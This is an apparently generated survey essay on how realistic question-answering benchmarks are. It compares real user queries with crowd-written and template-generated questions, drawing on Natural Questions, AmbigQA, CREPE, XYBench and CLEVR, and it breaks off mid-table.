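# Realism in Question-Answering Benchmarks

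## What a question-answering benchmark is made of and what makes it realistic

A question-answering benchmark consists of a fixed set of questions, the material needed to answer them, reference answers and a scoring rule. Researchers run a system on the questions, score its answers and usually report a single number. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and officials treat them as a forecast of how well the system will do when somebody needs an answer. That forecast assumes the test questions resemble the ones people ask, but often they don't. Programs generated the questions in some well-known sets from fixed sentence patterns, and paid workers wrote many of the others while looking at the answer.

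### One question and its parts

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built the *Natural Questions* benchmark (2019) from queries that people had typed into Google, such as "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode".

Several people must have typed this query, since the benchmark admits only queries that multiple users issued within a short period. Presumably they searched because they did not have the answer in front of them. The builders then ran the query and found a Wikipedia article, "Airplane mode", among the top five results. A system being tested receives the question and that whole article as evidence. Other benchmarks supply a single paragraph, a set of documents of which one may help, a text that the system must combine with outside knowledge, or no evidence at all.

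An annotator read the article and marked the paragraph that answers the question, plus a short answer, here "no". The paragraph explains that the setting suspends radio transmission and so disables telephony, and the reader must infer that calls are impossible. Benchmarks also differ in the form of the answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022), a survey of more than two hundred datasets, illustrates the options with the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879". For "When was Einstein born?" a system may point to "1879" in the text, pick it from a list, or write it out. If the question is "Was Einstein born in 1880?", it chooses between yes and no.

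The last component of a benchmark is its scoring rule. In the evaluation portion of Natural Questions, five annotators labelled each item. If at least two of them found an answer, a system earns credit for returning any answer that one of the five marked. Otherwise, it earns credit only for returning no answer.

A designer can change any of these parts without rewording the question. For example, if the benchmark supplies only the paragraph about radio transmission, the traveller's query becomes a reading exercise.

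### Asking to find out and asking to test

Rogers and colleagues treat the asker's intent as the most basic distinction among these datasets. People ask information-seeking questions to learn the answer, and probing questions to test a person or a machine on an answer they already know. Most information-seeking questions come from users of search engines, forums and programming help sites. Exam writers and crowd workers (people paid per item, usually online) write most of the probing questions, typically about a given paragraph or picture, where someone who wanted the answer would look for it instead of asking.

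The difference affects how questions are worded. *Dataset vs Reality* (Yu and Sun, 2022) lists questions from two benchmarks that share the same answer. For the answer "winter", crowd workers writing for SQuAD with a Wikipedia paragraph in front of them wrote "Which season is the most dry in Oklahoma?", while Google users typed "when do deer lose their antlers in california". The SQuAD question asks for a season, which someone would have no reason to do without knowing that the answer is one.

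Real queries and probing questions can be hard to tell apart. A college applicant might ask "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?", but the question is a probing one from SQuAD. Rogers and colleagues also warn that pairing a real query with a single document that probably contains the answer makes the item much more like a probing question, because the person who typed the query had no such document.

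Two experiments suggest how much easier a question becomes when it is paired with a passage that answers it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues simplified their own test by supplying the passage with the answer and guaranteeing that a short answer existed. One reading system's short-answer score rose by 57.7%, and they remark that the task in this form is roughly equivalent to SQuAD. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that scores on Natural Questions rose by up to 10% F1 when systems were given the correct paragraph and told whether the question had an answer, which was enough to pass a single human annotator. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of available answers that it finds. These systems are old, and the size of the effect probably differs for current ones, but part of the difficulty of a real question clearly lies in finding out whether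 there is an answer and where it is.

By this standard, Natural Questions falls somewhere in the middle. It gives the system one article, which the original searcher did not provide. But annotators marked no answer for 51% of the items, in some cases because the question was unclear, so the system still has to decide whether there is an answer to find.

### Realistic for what?

Researchers usually call realism in this sense ecological validity, the degree to which a test result holds in the situations where the system will be used. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces the term to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it for the correlation between a sensory cue and the object it indicates. Later writers broadened it to cover any resemblance between an experiment and "the real world". Holleman and colleagues think the broader version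 isn't very useful because critics who use it seldom state which situation they have in mind, and they recommend naming the situation.

That advice also applies to question answering. Rogers and colleagues point out that Google queries do not represent all the questions a person asks in a day. A set of search queries can therefore be a realistic test for a search engine but not for a tutor or a customer-service line.

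It also helps to identify which part of a benchmark is unrealistic. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Schmuckler's distinction between the content that goes into the model, the task it performs and the context of the interaction. The airplane-mode query has realistic content, but marking a paragraph in an encyclopedia article is a less realistic task, since the asker presumably wanted a yes or a no. The context can be unrealistic too, because researchers often send test questions to a model through its API, the channel meant for other software, while most people type into a chat window. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, accuracy differed by 3.4 percentage points between the two.

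### An ideal procedure and five departures from it

A fuller account of what a realistic test requires comes from de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. Their subject is any system that people operate in ordinary language to get something done, such as searching documents, booking flights or querying a database. They propose four steps:

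1. Identify a group of people who would benefit from such an interface for a particular task, and who would do better with it than with the tools they have.
2. Collect conversations in which these people attempt the task with a simulated system.
3. Train a model on the conversations.
4. Let people from the same group use the model, and measure how satisfied they are compared with a traditional interface or a competing model.

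The simulation in step 2 is called Wizard of Oz. A human "wizard" reads what the user types and carries it out, for instance by writing the database query. Realistic data comes from a deployed system, but nobody can deploy the system before there is data to train it. Using a human wizard avoids this circular problem. Ideally the user believes that the wizard is a machine, because people adjust their language to whoever is listening. De Vries and colleagues doubted that anyone in 2020 would believe this, because wizards respond so slowly, and they do not count it as a departure from the ideal if the user knows the wizard is human.

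They do count five others. Some benchmarks use synthetic language, which a program generates from a grammar or from templates (sentences with slots to fill). It is hard to make such text both varied and natural. One question in the CFQ dataset asks whether a man's sibling married a certain person, influenced the art director, director and executive producer of a film, and influenced somebody else. Other benchmarks set artificial tasks. In GuessWhat, a player asks yes-or-no questions to find a hidden object in a picture, and nobody needs an interface for that outside the game.

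Benchmarks very often depart from realism by leaving out the prospective users. The needs of blind people partly inspired VQA, a set of more than 750,000 questions about photographs, but sighted crowd workers wrote the questions. A later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people. These were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, nearly all began with "what", and 21% required reading text in the picture. Many could not be answered because the photograph was poor or showed the wrong thing. Models of the time performed poorly on VizWiz.

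When researchers cannot find users, they fall back on scripts and priming. They give workers a written scenario, and its wording ends up in the data. In MultiWOZ, a set of booking dialogues, one worker's prompt described a restaurant that should serve Chinese food and be in the south. The worker asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues suggest that an ordinary customer would just say "Chinese restaurant". The scripts also limit a search for a hotel or restaurant to two attempts, so the dialogues include no customers who are hard to please.

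The last departure from realism is the single-turn interface, in which the user asks one question and the exchange ends. It affects even the datasets that de Vries and colleagues regard as much more realistic than the rest, such as Natural Questions. They cite a small Wizard-of-Oz study of people querying a database, in which 36% of the questions depended on what had come before.

De Vries and colleagues offer a taxonomy with examples, but they do not measure how far each departure from realism distorts a score, and they concede that many benchmarks have several departures that are hard to separate. VizWiz comes closest to a measured effect, but its photographs changed along with its questions. De Vries and colleagues recommend only that researchers collect a small realistic set for testing and train on whatever data is plentiful. They needed wizards because so few people used such systems,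 whereas Wang and colleagues now put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. Records of what users ask therefore exist, but companies seldom release them because of privacy concerns and the records' commercial value.

### How common the problem is

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) coded 445 papers on language model benchmarks, and one item in its codebook was whether "a person [would] really use a model in this way". The papers came from 46,114 published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 mentioned a benchmark and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and accepted the final 445.

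Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used a complete real-world task, such as turning a request into a correct database query. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% contained only constructed tasks. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks, took items from existing benchmarks in 42.6%, and had language models generate them in 31.2%. Many benchmarks used more than one source.

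These figures cover language-model benchmarks of every kind, so the rates for question answering alone could differ. The review also doesn't cover tests that companies release outside the conferences. The coding took judgment, and on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

One result deserves a closer look than its headline invites. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Their codebook shows what lies behind the number. In 119 cases the reviewers had classed the benchmark as realistic already, and in only 23 had the authors set their scores beside results from a more realistic setting. For 308 the entry was a plain no. So the check that would settle whether a benchmark's score carries over is one that hardly anybody runs. (The 119 also sit oddly beside the finding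 that fewer than a tenth of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which suggests that reviewers applied "realistic" rather generously.)

Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes many standard benchmarks as synthetic or highly constrained, but calls newer ones such as GDPval a meaningful step towards real work. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations between people and chat assistants, and finds that the benchmarks lean towards science and fact lookup, while users want broader knowledge that they can apply.

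### Hard questions and wrong keys

Questions can be hard without being realistic. VQA's instructions described a smart robot that understood a lot about images and asked sighted workers to stump it with a question any human could easily answer. This selects for questions the workers imagined a machine would find hard. Blind people's questions were also hard for machines, but because of blurred photographs and text on labels, so a model could improve a good deal on VQA's questions without becoming more useful to a blind person. A realistic question can also be easy, like the airplane-mode query, which a careful reader can answer from one sentence.

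A real question can also have a wrong reference answer. The questions in Natural Questions all came from Google's users, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that when four experts checked a sample of its short answers, they judged 51% clearly correct, 33% correct but debatable and 16% wrong. A system scored against a single annotator would sometimes be marked wrong for a correct answer, which is part of the case for using five. These errors also spread because benchmark builders copy labels from older sets without rechecking them, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) documents. The rate can be much higher than 16%. *SALUS* (2026) gives an estimated error rate of 37% for the development portion of BIRD, a benchmark of questions over databases.

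## How people ask when they want an answer

Search logs are the oldest large source of real questions, and they consist mostly of fragments. Bendersky and Croft analysed about 15 million queries typed into Microsoft's MSN search engine over one month. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) reports that the average query had 2.4 words, 90.3% had fewer than five, and 99.9% had fewer than twelve. The airplane-mode query from Natural Questions has nine words, so it would have been among the longest tenth.

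Later counts are slightly higher. *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection* (2018) reports average query lengths of 3.2 and 3.0 words in two datasets, and Bendersky and Croft had earlier found the average rising. But a 2020 estimate, cited in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), put 82% of American queries at three words or fewer. These counts cover different search engines and groups of users, so they can't show how fast queries have grown. Length also depends on the subject. In *Evaluating How Developers Use General-Purpose Web-Search for Code Retrieval* (2018), searches about code averaged 4.7 words and other searches 2.3. At these lengths, full questions can be only a minority of searches, so a benchmark that keeps only queries phrased as questions samples that minority.

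People write short queries partly out of learned habit. In *Towards Query Logs for Privacy Studies* (2020), 100 crowd workers turned 5,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, into search queries. Their queries averaged 6.15 words, which is long for a web search but short for a Stack Exchange post. Most people believe that search engines make little use of prepositions and conjunctions, so they leave those words out.

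### What people ask chat assistants about climate change

Chat assistants accept much longer messages, and people use them for more than looking up facts. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang used a language model to extract climate questions from two public collections of chat logs, 1,706 from WildChat and 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They added 3,033 questions that the French public had asked ClimateQ&A, a specialised assistant. They compared all these with the 3,083 questions in ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks.

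A language model then labelled each question by topic, by intent (what the asker is trying to do) and by the form of answer the asker expects. A question could have up to three labels of each kind, and the more relevant ones counted for more. The labels give each collection a profile, and the researchers compared profiles by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two collections divide their questions among the categories in the same proportions. The three sets of user questions scored between 0.94 and 0.98 against each other on topic, even though a French climate website and a general chat log presumably attract rather different people. The benchmark looked quite unlike them:

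| | Benchmark questions | Users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Mostly atmospheric science and climate processes, whose share is about 63 points higher than among users | Many topics, with much more on climate policy and the energy transition |
| Intent | Up to 60% fact lookup | About 20% fact lookup, with more requests for advice and for help with writing |
| Form of answer | A single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice option | A paragraph, several paragraphs or a list |

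The differences in intent and form remained when Liu, Xie and Jiang compared only questions about atmospheric science, which suggests that they don't arise only because the topic lends itself to factual questions. The researchers also collected 1,023 questions from climate forums on Reddit, and found that people ask each other about much the same topics as they ask a machine. People's intents varied more with the setting. About 37% of the Reddit questions and 33% of those to ClimateQ&A asked for reasoning or causes, while the general chat logs contained more requests to write something.

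The study compares user questions with only one benchmark family, a graduate-level textbook quiz, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of climate benchmarks. More than four-fifths of the quiz questions come from its fully synthetic portion. The researchers kept only the first message of each user conversation, which removes every follow-up question. They also didn't run any system on the questions, so it is still unknown how much a model's score would change on a better-matched set.

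### Questions with several right answers

Two American football players are named Clay Matthews, one with 69.5 career sacks and the other with 91.5, but someone who types "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" presumably thinks the question is clear. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) looked for ambiguous questions like this among 14,042 from Natural Questions. They gave crowd workers each question and a Wikipedia-only search box, and asked for every plausible answer, each with a rewording of the question that only that answer would fit.

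Workers found more than one answer for 47% of the training questions and over half of the development and test questions. The training figure is probably too low, since only one worker annotated each question and a second might have found another reading. The test figure may overestimate the rate for ordinary queries because the test portion contains extra difficult questions.

People could rarely have avoided ambiguity in their questions, because many ambiguities become apparent only after some reading. Min and colleagues sorted 100 items by type of ambiguity, with some items in several types. In 39%, the question did not specify which event it meant. For example, one person asked in which season two characters of *Grey's Anatomy* get married, but they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. In 27%, the question left out some property, such as whether a count of episodes includes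 a special. In 23%, the question named a person or thing that shares its name with another.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured how this affects accuracy. They put 1,000 of these questions to ten models, with GPT-4.1 among the strongest. Without supporting text, the models answered on average 54% of the unambiguous questions correctly and 46% of the ambiguous ones. Adding Wikipedia passages raised these figures to 67% and 55%, which widened the gap. Su and Cardie suggest that passages can supply missing knowledge but not the asker's intent, which an ambiguous question leaves out. Current models are far ahead of the ones tested, but they still can't determine which Clay Matthews an asker meant just by having more knowledge.

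### What the asker leaves out

Some questions are unclear only because the system doesn't know when or where they were asked. "When does the new family guy season come out?" was clear on the day someone typed it. About 13% of the items that Min and colleagues sorted depended on time in this way. Other questions depend on place. *Knowing but Not Showing* includes one about when MasterChef Junior starts in 2018, and the date differs between the United States and Britain.

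A benchmark needs reference answers that stay correct, so its builders tend to remove questions whose answers change over time or rewrite them. Min and colleagues told workers to rewrite these questions to ask about at most the three most recent events before January 1, 2018. A question about the new season of Family Guy became three questions, about seasons 14, 15 and 16. This is a reasonable way to keep the test stable, but someone who wanted to watch the new season would not have asked about season 14.

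A person who lacked the context to answer a question would ask for it, but the models that Su and Cardie tested almost never did. They gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models, which asked most often, requested clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given passages. Yet when Su and Cardie asked them directly whether a question was ambiguous, most flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, along with quite a few of the clear ones.

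This probably understates how often an assistant would ask a clarifying question in ordinary use, because the researchers told the models to answer directly. But most question-answering benchmarks impose the same rule through their scoring. If only answers that match the reference get credit, a model that replies "Which country are you in?" scores zero.

### False assumptions

"How exactly is current stored in power plants?" has no direct answer because power plants don't store current, so a useful reply corrects the assumption. The question comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from the forum for *CREPE*. These average 16 words, several times the length of a typical search query.

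For each question, two annotators read the most upvoted reply and judged whether it exposed a false assumption in the question, and a third settled any disagreement. They found false assumptions in about 25% of the questions. Some were explicit, as in the power plant question, but others were harder to spot. One person asked how martial artists avoid breaking their hands on cement blocks, and the top reply explained that the blocks aren't very strong.

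I would not carry the 25% over to questions in general.

The forum attracts people who are puzzled by something, often because they believe something false, and Yu and colleagues kept only questions with many upvotes. Another group that used the same forum counted false assumptions in only 10% of questions, because it left out replies that reject an assumption only in part. Yu and colleagues put the rate in Natural Questions below 5%, probably because its builders filtered the queries heavily. Filtering can therefore remove many of the false assumptions that are common in real questions.

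Yu and colleagues then tested whether systems from 2022 could detect the false assumptions. Their best system that had to find its own evidence scored 67.1, compared with 47.8 for random guessing. People who searched the web scored 70.9, and people who could read the top reply scored 85.1. The task is hard for people too, and roughly half of the errors they made when searching the web were on cases where the right label was debatable.

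CREPE has no matching versions of its questions without the false assumption, so it can't show how much the assumption lowers accuracy. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes closer by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task in existing benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, a single misleading sentence cut the accuracy of GPT 5.5 from 45.4% to 38.2% and that of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 51.8% to 48.5%. Accuracy often fell further when the model had to carry out a task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

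Since the rest of each task stayed the same, the suggestion is the likely cause of these drops. But most of the suggestions were written by language models that had the correct solution and were trying to mislead. A user's honest mistake may be easier or harder to spot. The exam questions were also probing questions even before the suggestions were added.

### Asking for help with the wrong approach

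A person can also be wrong about what to ask for. Someone whose frosting keeps sliding off their cupcakes might ask how to thicken it, when the problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which someone wants to achieve X, assumes that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, tests whether models notice this mistake.

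Its most realistic part consists of 1,557 questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. The builders picked questions where a reply or comment mentioned the "XY problem", then removed those where answering the literal request would have been enough. Five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered each question once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged what each answer contained and what it focused on.

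In *XYBench* (2026), between 59% and 71% of the models' answers mentioned a solution to the user's underlying goal, compared with 67% of the top human answers. But only 35–41% of the models' answers concentrated on that goal, compared with 55% of the top human answers. Another 47–57% of the models' answers concentrated on the approach the user had asked about. When the models had to choose between two finished answers, they picked the one centred on the goal 71–84% of the time. Asking the models to correct misconceptions made them identify more of these but hardly changed the emphasis of their answers.

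Two features of the design make the gap between models and people less certain than it looks. The builders used the highest-scored human answers to establish what the user really wanted, so people's answers helped define the target used in scoring. Emphasis was also the hardest thing to judge. Two human reviewers agreed with the model judge on it only 74–80% of the time, compared with 97.5–100% on whether a solution appeared at all.

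XYBench as a whole is less realistic than its Stack Overflow part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 6,272 of the 8,115 items (77%) from WikiHow guides, basing each on a mistake that a beginner might make, though Ai2 describes all the items as real-world questions. People who checked samples found every label correct for 84% of the Stack Overflow items and 68.5% of the WikiHow ones. XYBench also can't show how common such requests are, because its builders searched for them specifically.

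### Typing errors and misheard words

Questions also pick up errors before they reach the system. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, measured this with 1,190 of SQuAD's crowd-written questions. Three people read the questions aloud, and Google's speech recognizer transcribed them with a word error rate of 31%. "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" became a question about "Santa's defense players".

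Performance fell by different amounts for spoken, typed and translated questions. The language model BERT had an F1 of 84.7 on the original questions, 81.8 on questions that people had retyped, and 67.1 on transcribed speech. Machine translation from German lowered its score by about 5 points, and translation from Thai and Arabic lowered it considerably more. Part of the loss on speech came from missing punctuation rather than misheard words. Speech recognizers usually omit punctuation, and removing it from the original questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points.

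Ravichander and colleagues also made artificial versions of the errors, but these were poor substitutes for real ones. A program that hit neighbouring keys did far more harm than real typists, lowering BERT's score to 73.6, compared with 81.8 for real typos. Synthetic speech did too little harm, because the recognizer transcribed it much more accurately than human speech, and BERT's score fell only to 77.0.

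Even the human versions were somewhat artificial. The typists copied a question they could see, so they never had to guess how to spell a name, but they couldn't see or correct their own typing. About half of the retyped questions differed from the original by at least one character, which may not match the rate in ordinary use. Speech recognizers and language models have both improved since 2021, so the losses are probably smaller now.

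### Many wordings for one need

People who want the same answer word their questions differently. WikiAnswers, a site where users answer each other's questions, let users mark questions as duplicates. Abujabal, Saha Roy and colleagues (2018) used these marks in *ComQA* to collect different wordings of the same question. The marks were unreliable, and one group of ten questions about Henry VII's sons asked for four different things, including who his eldest son was and when that son died. Crowd workers separated such questions, and the finished set has 11,214 questions in 4,834 groups, or a little over two wordings per group. In a sample of 300 questions, 8% were telegraphic, such as "Neyo first album?"

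The best system tested scored an F1 of 51.0 on WebQuestions, an older set drawn from search engine logs, and 22.4 on ComQA. The gap can't be put down to wording alone, because 32% of ComQA questions combine several facts, against 2% in WebQuestions. Researchers could test the effect of wording more cleanly by giving a system every wording of the same need from ComQA's question groups and counting how often its answer changes.

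Building the dataset also removed some untidy questions. Abujabal and colleagues dropped about 1,600 of 6,400 groups of questions because no two of three workers gave the same answer. Some of those questions were subjective, and others lacked necessary information, such as one that asked who was elected vice president in 1796 without naming a country. They had already discarded questions that began with "why", since these call for an explanation instead of a short answer.

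### Whose questions are missing

Most of this evidence comes from people who wrote in English on a public website or agreed to share their chats. Liu, Xie and Jiang warn that people who agree to share may differ from those who don't, and that English speakers dominate the public chat logs, although the logs cover many languages. People who consider their questions too private to share are presumably missing, which matters most for subjects like health. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Pu and colleagues note that patients' questions often contain false assumptions, and that a safe reply usually corrects the misconception and then addresses the patient's situation instead of the literal question.

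Each kind of source also has its own gap. Abujabal and colleagues argue that search logs favour simple questions that search engines already answer well, while people often post questions on community sites because a search failed. Forums leave out people who read without posting. CREPE further selects questions by upvotes, and XYBench by a commenter's diagnosis, which removes questions that nobody noticed.

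Query length varies with age and sex. In *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection*, women wrote more of the long queries than men did, and younger people were more likely to type complete sentences. Ravichander and colleagues point out that people with visual or motor impairments often rely on speech. A text log of a spoken question contains only the speech recognizer's transcription.

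## Questions generated from templates

A benchmark builder can keep ambiguity and false assumptions out of a test from the start by having a program write the questions. The program computes each answer before it writes the question, so it produces only probing questions, which nobody needs answered.

Early template-generated sets were small. DAQUAR, a set of questions about images, included 420 questions generated from eight templates. SHAPES had 15,616 questions, but only 244 of them were distinct. The best-known early example in text is bAbI (2015), in which a program writes a few simple sentences and a question about them. For instance, it may describe people walking between rooms and then ask where one of them is. Each bAbI task tests one clearly defined ability.

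### How CLEVR makes a question

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to pictures on a much larger scale. Chart benchmarks such as FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA later used templates in a similar way.

CLEVR's generator first makes a scene as data by placing three to ten objects at random. Each is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, small or large, shiny metal or matte rubber, and one of eight colours. The generator records each object's attributes and position, and which objects lie to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind which others. It works only from this record. Rendering software turns the record into a picture, which is all the system being tested is given.

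To make a question, the generator runs a chain of simple functions on the list. Suppose a scene has a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" corresponds to this chain:

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the whole scene | All three objects |
| 2 | Keep the cylinders | The grey cylinder |
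| 3 | Check that exactly one object is left | The grey cylinder |
| 4 | Find everything behind it | The large brown cube |
| 5 | Keep the cubes | The large brown cube |
| 6 | Check that exactly one object is left | The large brown cube |
| 7 | Look up its colour | Brown |

The result of the last step is the reference answer. The generator then puts the values it used in the chain, here "cube", "behind" and "cylinder", into the slots of a text template. Slots can also be left empty, so the template "How many COLOR MATERIAL things are there?" can become "How many red things are there?"

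The generator rejects ill-posed and degenerate questions. An ill-posed question has a description that fits the wrong number of objects. If two cubes stood behind the cylinder, step 6 would find two objects instead of one and the chain would stop with an error. A degenerate question includes a detail that isn't needed to answer it. If the scene had only one cube, the question wouldn't need to mention the cylinder.

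Most combinations of values fail one of these checks, so the generator fills the slots one at a time and uses the scene to rule out failing combinations early. If the scene has no sphere, for example, the generator never tries a question about what lies to the left of the sphere. It also discards some acceptable questions so that the possible answers to each type of question occur about equally often.

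These checks make the reference answers trustworthy, but they remove much of what makes real questions hard. Similar checks would reject the ambiguous question about Clay Matthews and the one that assumes power plants store current. Someone who asks about a sphere that isn't there needs to be told so, but CLEVR never tests whether a system would do that.

Researchers still use this method. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a generator with twelve colours and seven task types. The generator fills templates from a symbolic scene, and tries again whenever a question would compare a set with itself or ask about an attribute that no object in the scene has.

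### A million questions from 90 families

CLEVR has 999,968 questions about 100,000 pictures, and 853,554 of the questions are distinct. They all come from 90 question families, each consisting of one chain of functions with slots and an average of four text templates that express it. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two templates for each family, had crowd workers reword them, and added synonyms for the shapes, colours and materials. The roughly 360 templates produce an average of about 2,400 distinct questions each.

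The number of possible questions grows so fast because the choices for each slot multiply. A description of an object can include or omit its size, colour, material and shape, which allows 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 descriptions. A template that relates two such objects by one of four directions can therefore be filled in 324 × 324 × 4 ways, or about 420,000, before the checks. Some CLEVR templates have up to 19 slots.

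The number of distinct questions is therefore a poor measure of how varied they are. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, showed that a system has to learn few patterns to answer CLEVR's questions. Their system translates a question into a chain of functions and runs the chain on its own description of the picture. They trained it first on questions paired with their correct chains, then on ordinary questions and answers. With one question-and-chain pair from each family, it answered 74.4% of CLEVR's questions correctly. With two from each family it answered 89.5%, and with three, or 270 pairs in all, it answered 99.8%.

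### The case for artificial questions

CLEVR's name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues worried that systems were doing something similar with questions about photographs. A system can correctly answer "What covers the ground?" with "snow" without understanding the picture, because people tend to ask about the ground when there is snow on it.

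A generator can remove most cues that let a model guess the answer from the question alone. Johnson and colleagues tested a model that read CLEVR's questions but never saw the pictures. When the question asked for an object's attribute, the model's accuracy was close to chance, which is 50% for size and material (two options each), 33.3% for shape (three options) and 12.5% for colour (eight options). The control was weaker for other questions. The model got 60% when asked whether something was present, where guessing would give 50%, and 42% on counting questions. One possible reason is that longer descriptions fit fewer objects, so the length of a question hints at its answer.

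The chain of functions also shows which abilities a question needs, so researchers can see where a system fails. In 2016 every system that Johnson and colleagues tested scored about 50% when asked whether two objects had the same colour, size, material or shape, although the best could often name these attributes for a single object. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the systems couldn't hold two objects in memory to compare them.

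Shortcuts that pass the checks can still be found by computation. In the example scene both cubes are brown, so a system that ignores the cylinder still gets the right answer. Johnson and colleagues looked for such cases by removing functions from each chain until the answer changed. The example's seven steps shrink to four, which amount to "What color is the cube?". Accuracy on questions about attributes hardly depended on the original length of the chain, but it was lower when the shortened chain was longer.

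Generated scenes can also separate attributes that usually occur together. Johnson and colleagues made one version of CLEVR with cubes in four of the colours and cylinders in the other four, and another version with the colours swapped. Their best system, trained on the first version, named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time there and 51% on the swapped version. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, reports that many later models were nearly perfect on ordinary CLEVR but scored much lower on the swapped colours.

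Yi and colleagues traced this failure to one component. Their system's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9% when the colours changed, because the part that recognised shapes had learned to rely on colour. When they gave that part greyscale pictures, accuracy on the swapped version was 98.4%, with no changes needed to the parts that interpreted the question and ran the chain.

Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024), in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, used the scene data to give some models a complete written description of the scene instead of the picture. On CLEVR, GPT-4 with the description was about 17% more accurate than GPT-4V with the picture, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in getting information out of the picture. To check whether the models had memorised the test, they also asked the questions with neither the picture nor the description. Accuracy was 36.85%,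 almost exactly the 36.86% expected from chance.

Benchmark builders can easily check generated answers. A program recomputed the answers to all 9,000 questions in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* and found no mismatches. The human-marked answers in Natural Questions, by contrast, contain many errors.

Johnson and colleagues wrote that accuracy on CLEVR was not an end goal, that a hand-built system with knowledge of CLEVR's world might do well on it and fail in real settings, and that researchers should use it together with other benchmarks. This is a sound defence of CLEVR as a tool for locating faults, but it doesn't show that a high score carries over to questions people write.

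### The same pictures with people's questions

A year later, much the same group tested this with CLEVR-Humans, a question set introduced in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017). They showed CLEVR pictures to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked for questions that would be hard for a smart robot to answer. The workers first saw examples of CLEVR questions, and could ask only questions whose answers were among those used in CLEVR. Three other workers answered each question, and the researchers dropped any that a majority got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing.

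Because the pictures and possible answers are the same as in CLEVR, a fall in accuracy must come from the questions. Some only reword CLEVR questions. Others use CLEVR's concepts differently, since people don't always use "left" and "right" according to its geometric definitions. Others require abilities that CLEVR never tests. For example, to answer "What color is the object with a unique shape?", a system must find the shape that occurs only once, and no function in CLEVR does that directly.

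The researchers' own system translated each question into a chain of functions and used a separate small neural network for each function. The version they tested on both sets was trained on 18,000 of CLEVR's chains. It correctly answered 95.4% of CLEVR's questions, compared with 92.6% for crowd workers, and 54.0% of the questions written by people.

They then fine-tuned the system, training it further on the smaller, more specific set of human training questions. They updated only the part that reads the question, and accuracy rose to 66.6%. The whole gain came from better reading, so the system already had at least some of the visual skills it needed but had not been able to connect them to people's words.

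The 54.0% probably overstates the system's ability. *VQA with no questions-answers training* (2018) points out that the restriction to CLEVR's answers makes guessing easier and favours models trained on them. Anyone who can tell that a question asks for a yes or no, or for a size, has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, a model that was not given the pictures scored 27.5%.

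The workers who wrote the questions for CLEVR-Humans were asked to make them hard, as VQA's workers were, which tends to make the questions less realistic. The dataset also keeps most of the other differences from real question-asking, since the workers were looking at the picture and already knew the answer.

### What later systems scored

Later systems came closer to a perfect score on CLEVR but did little better on the questions written by people. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

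| System | CLEVR | Human questions | Human questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on CLEVR* | | | |
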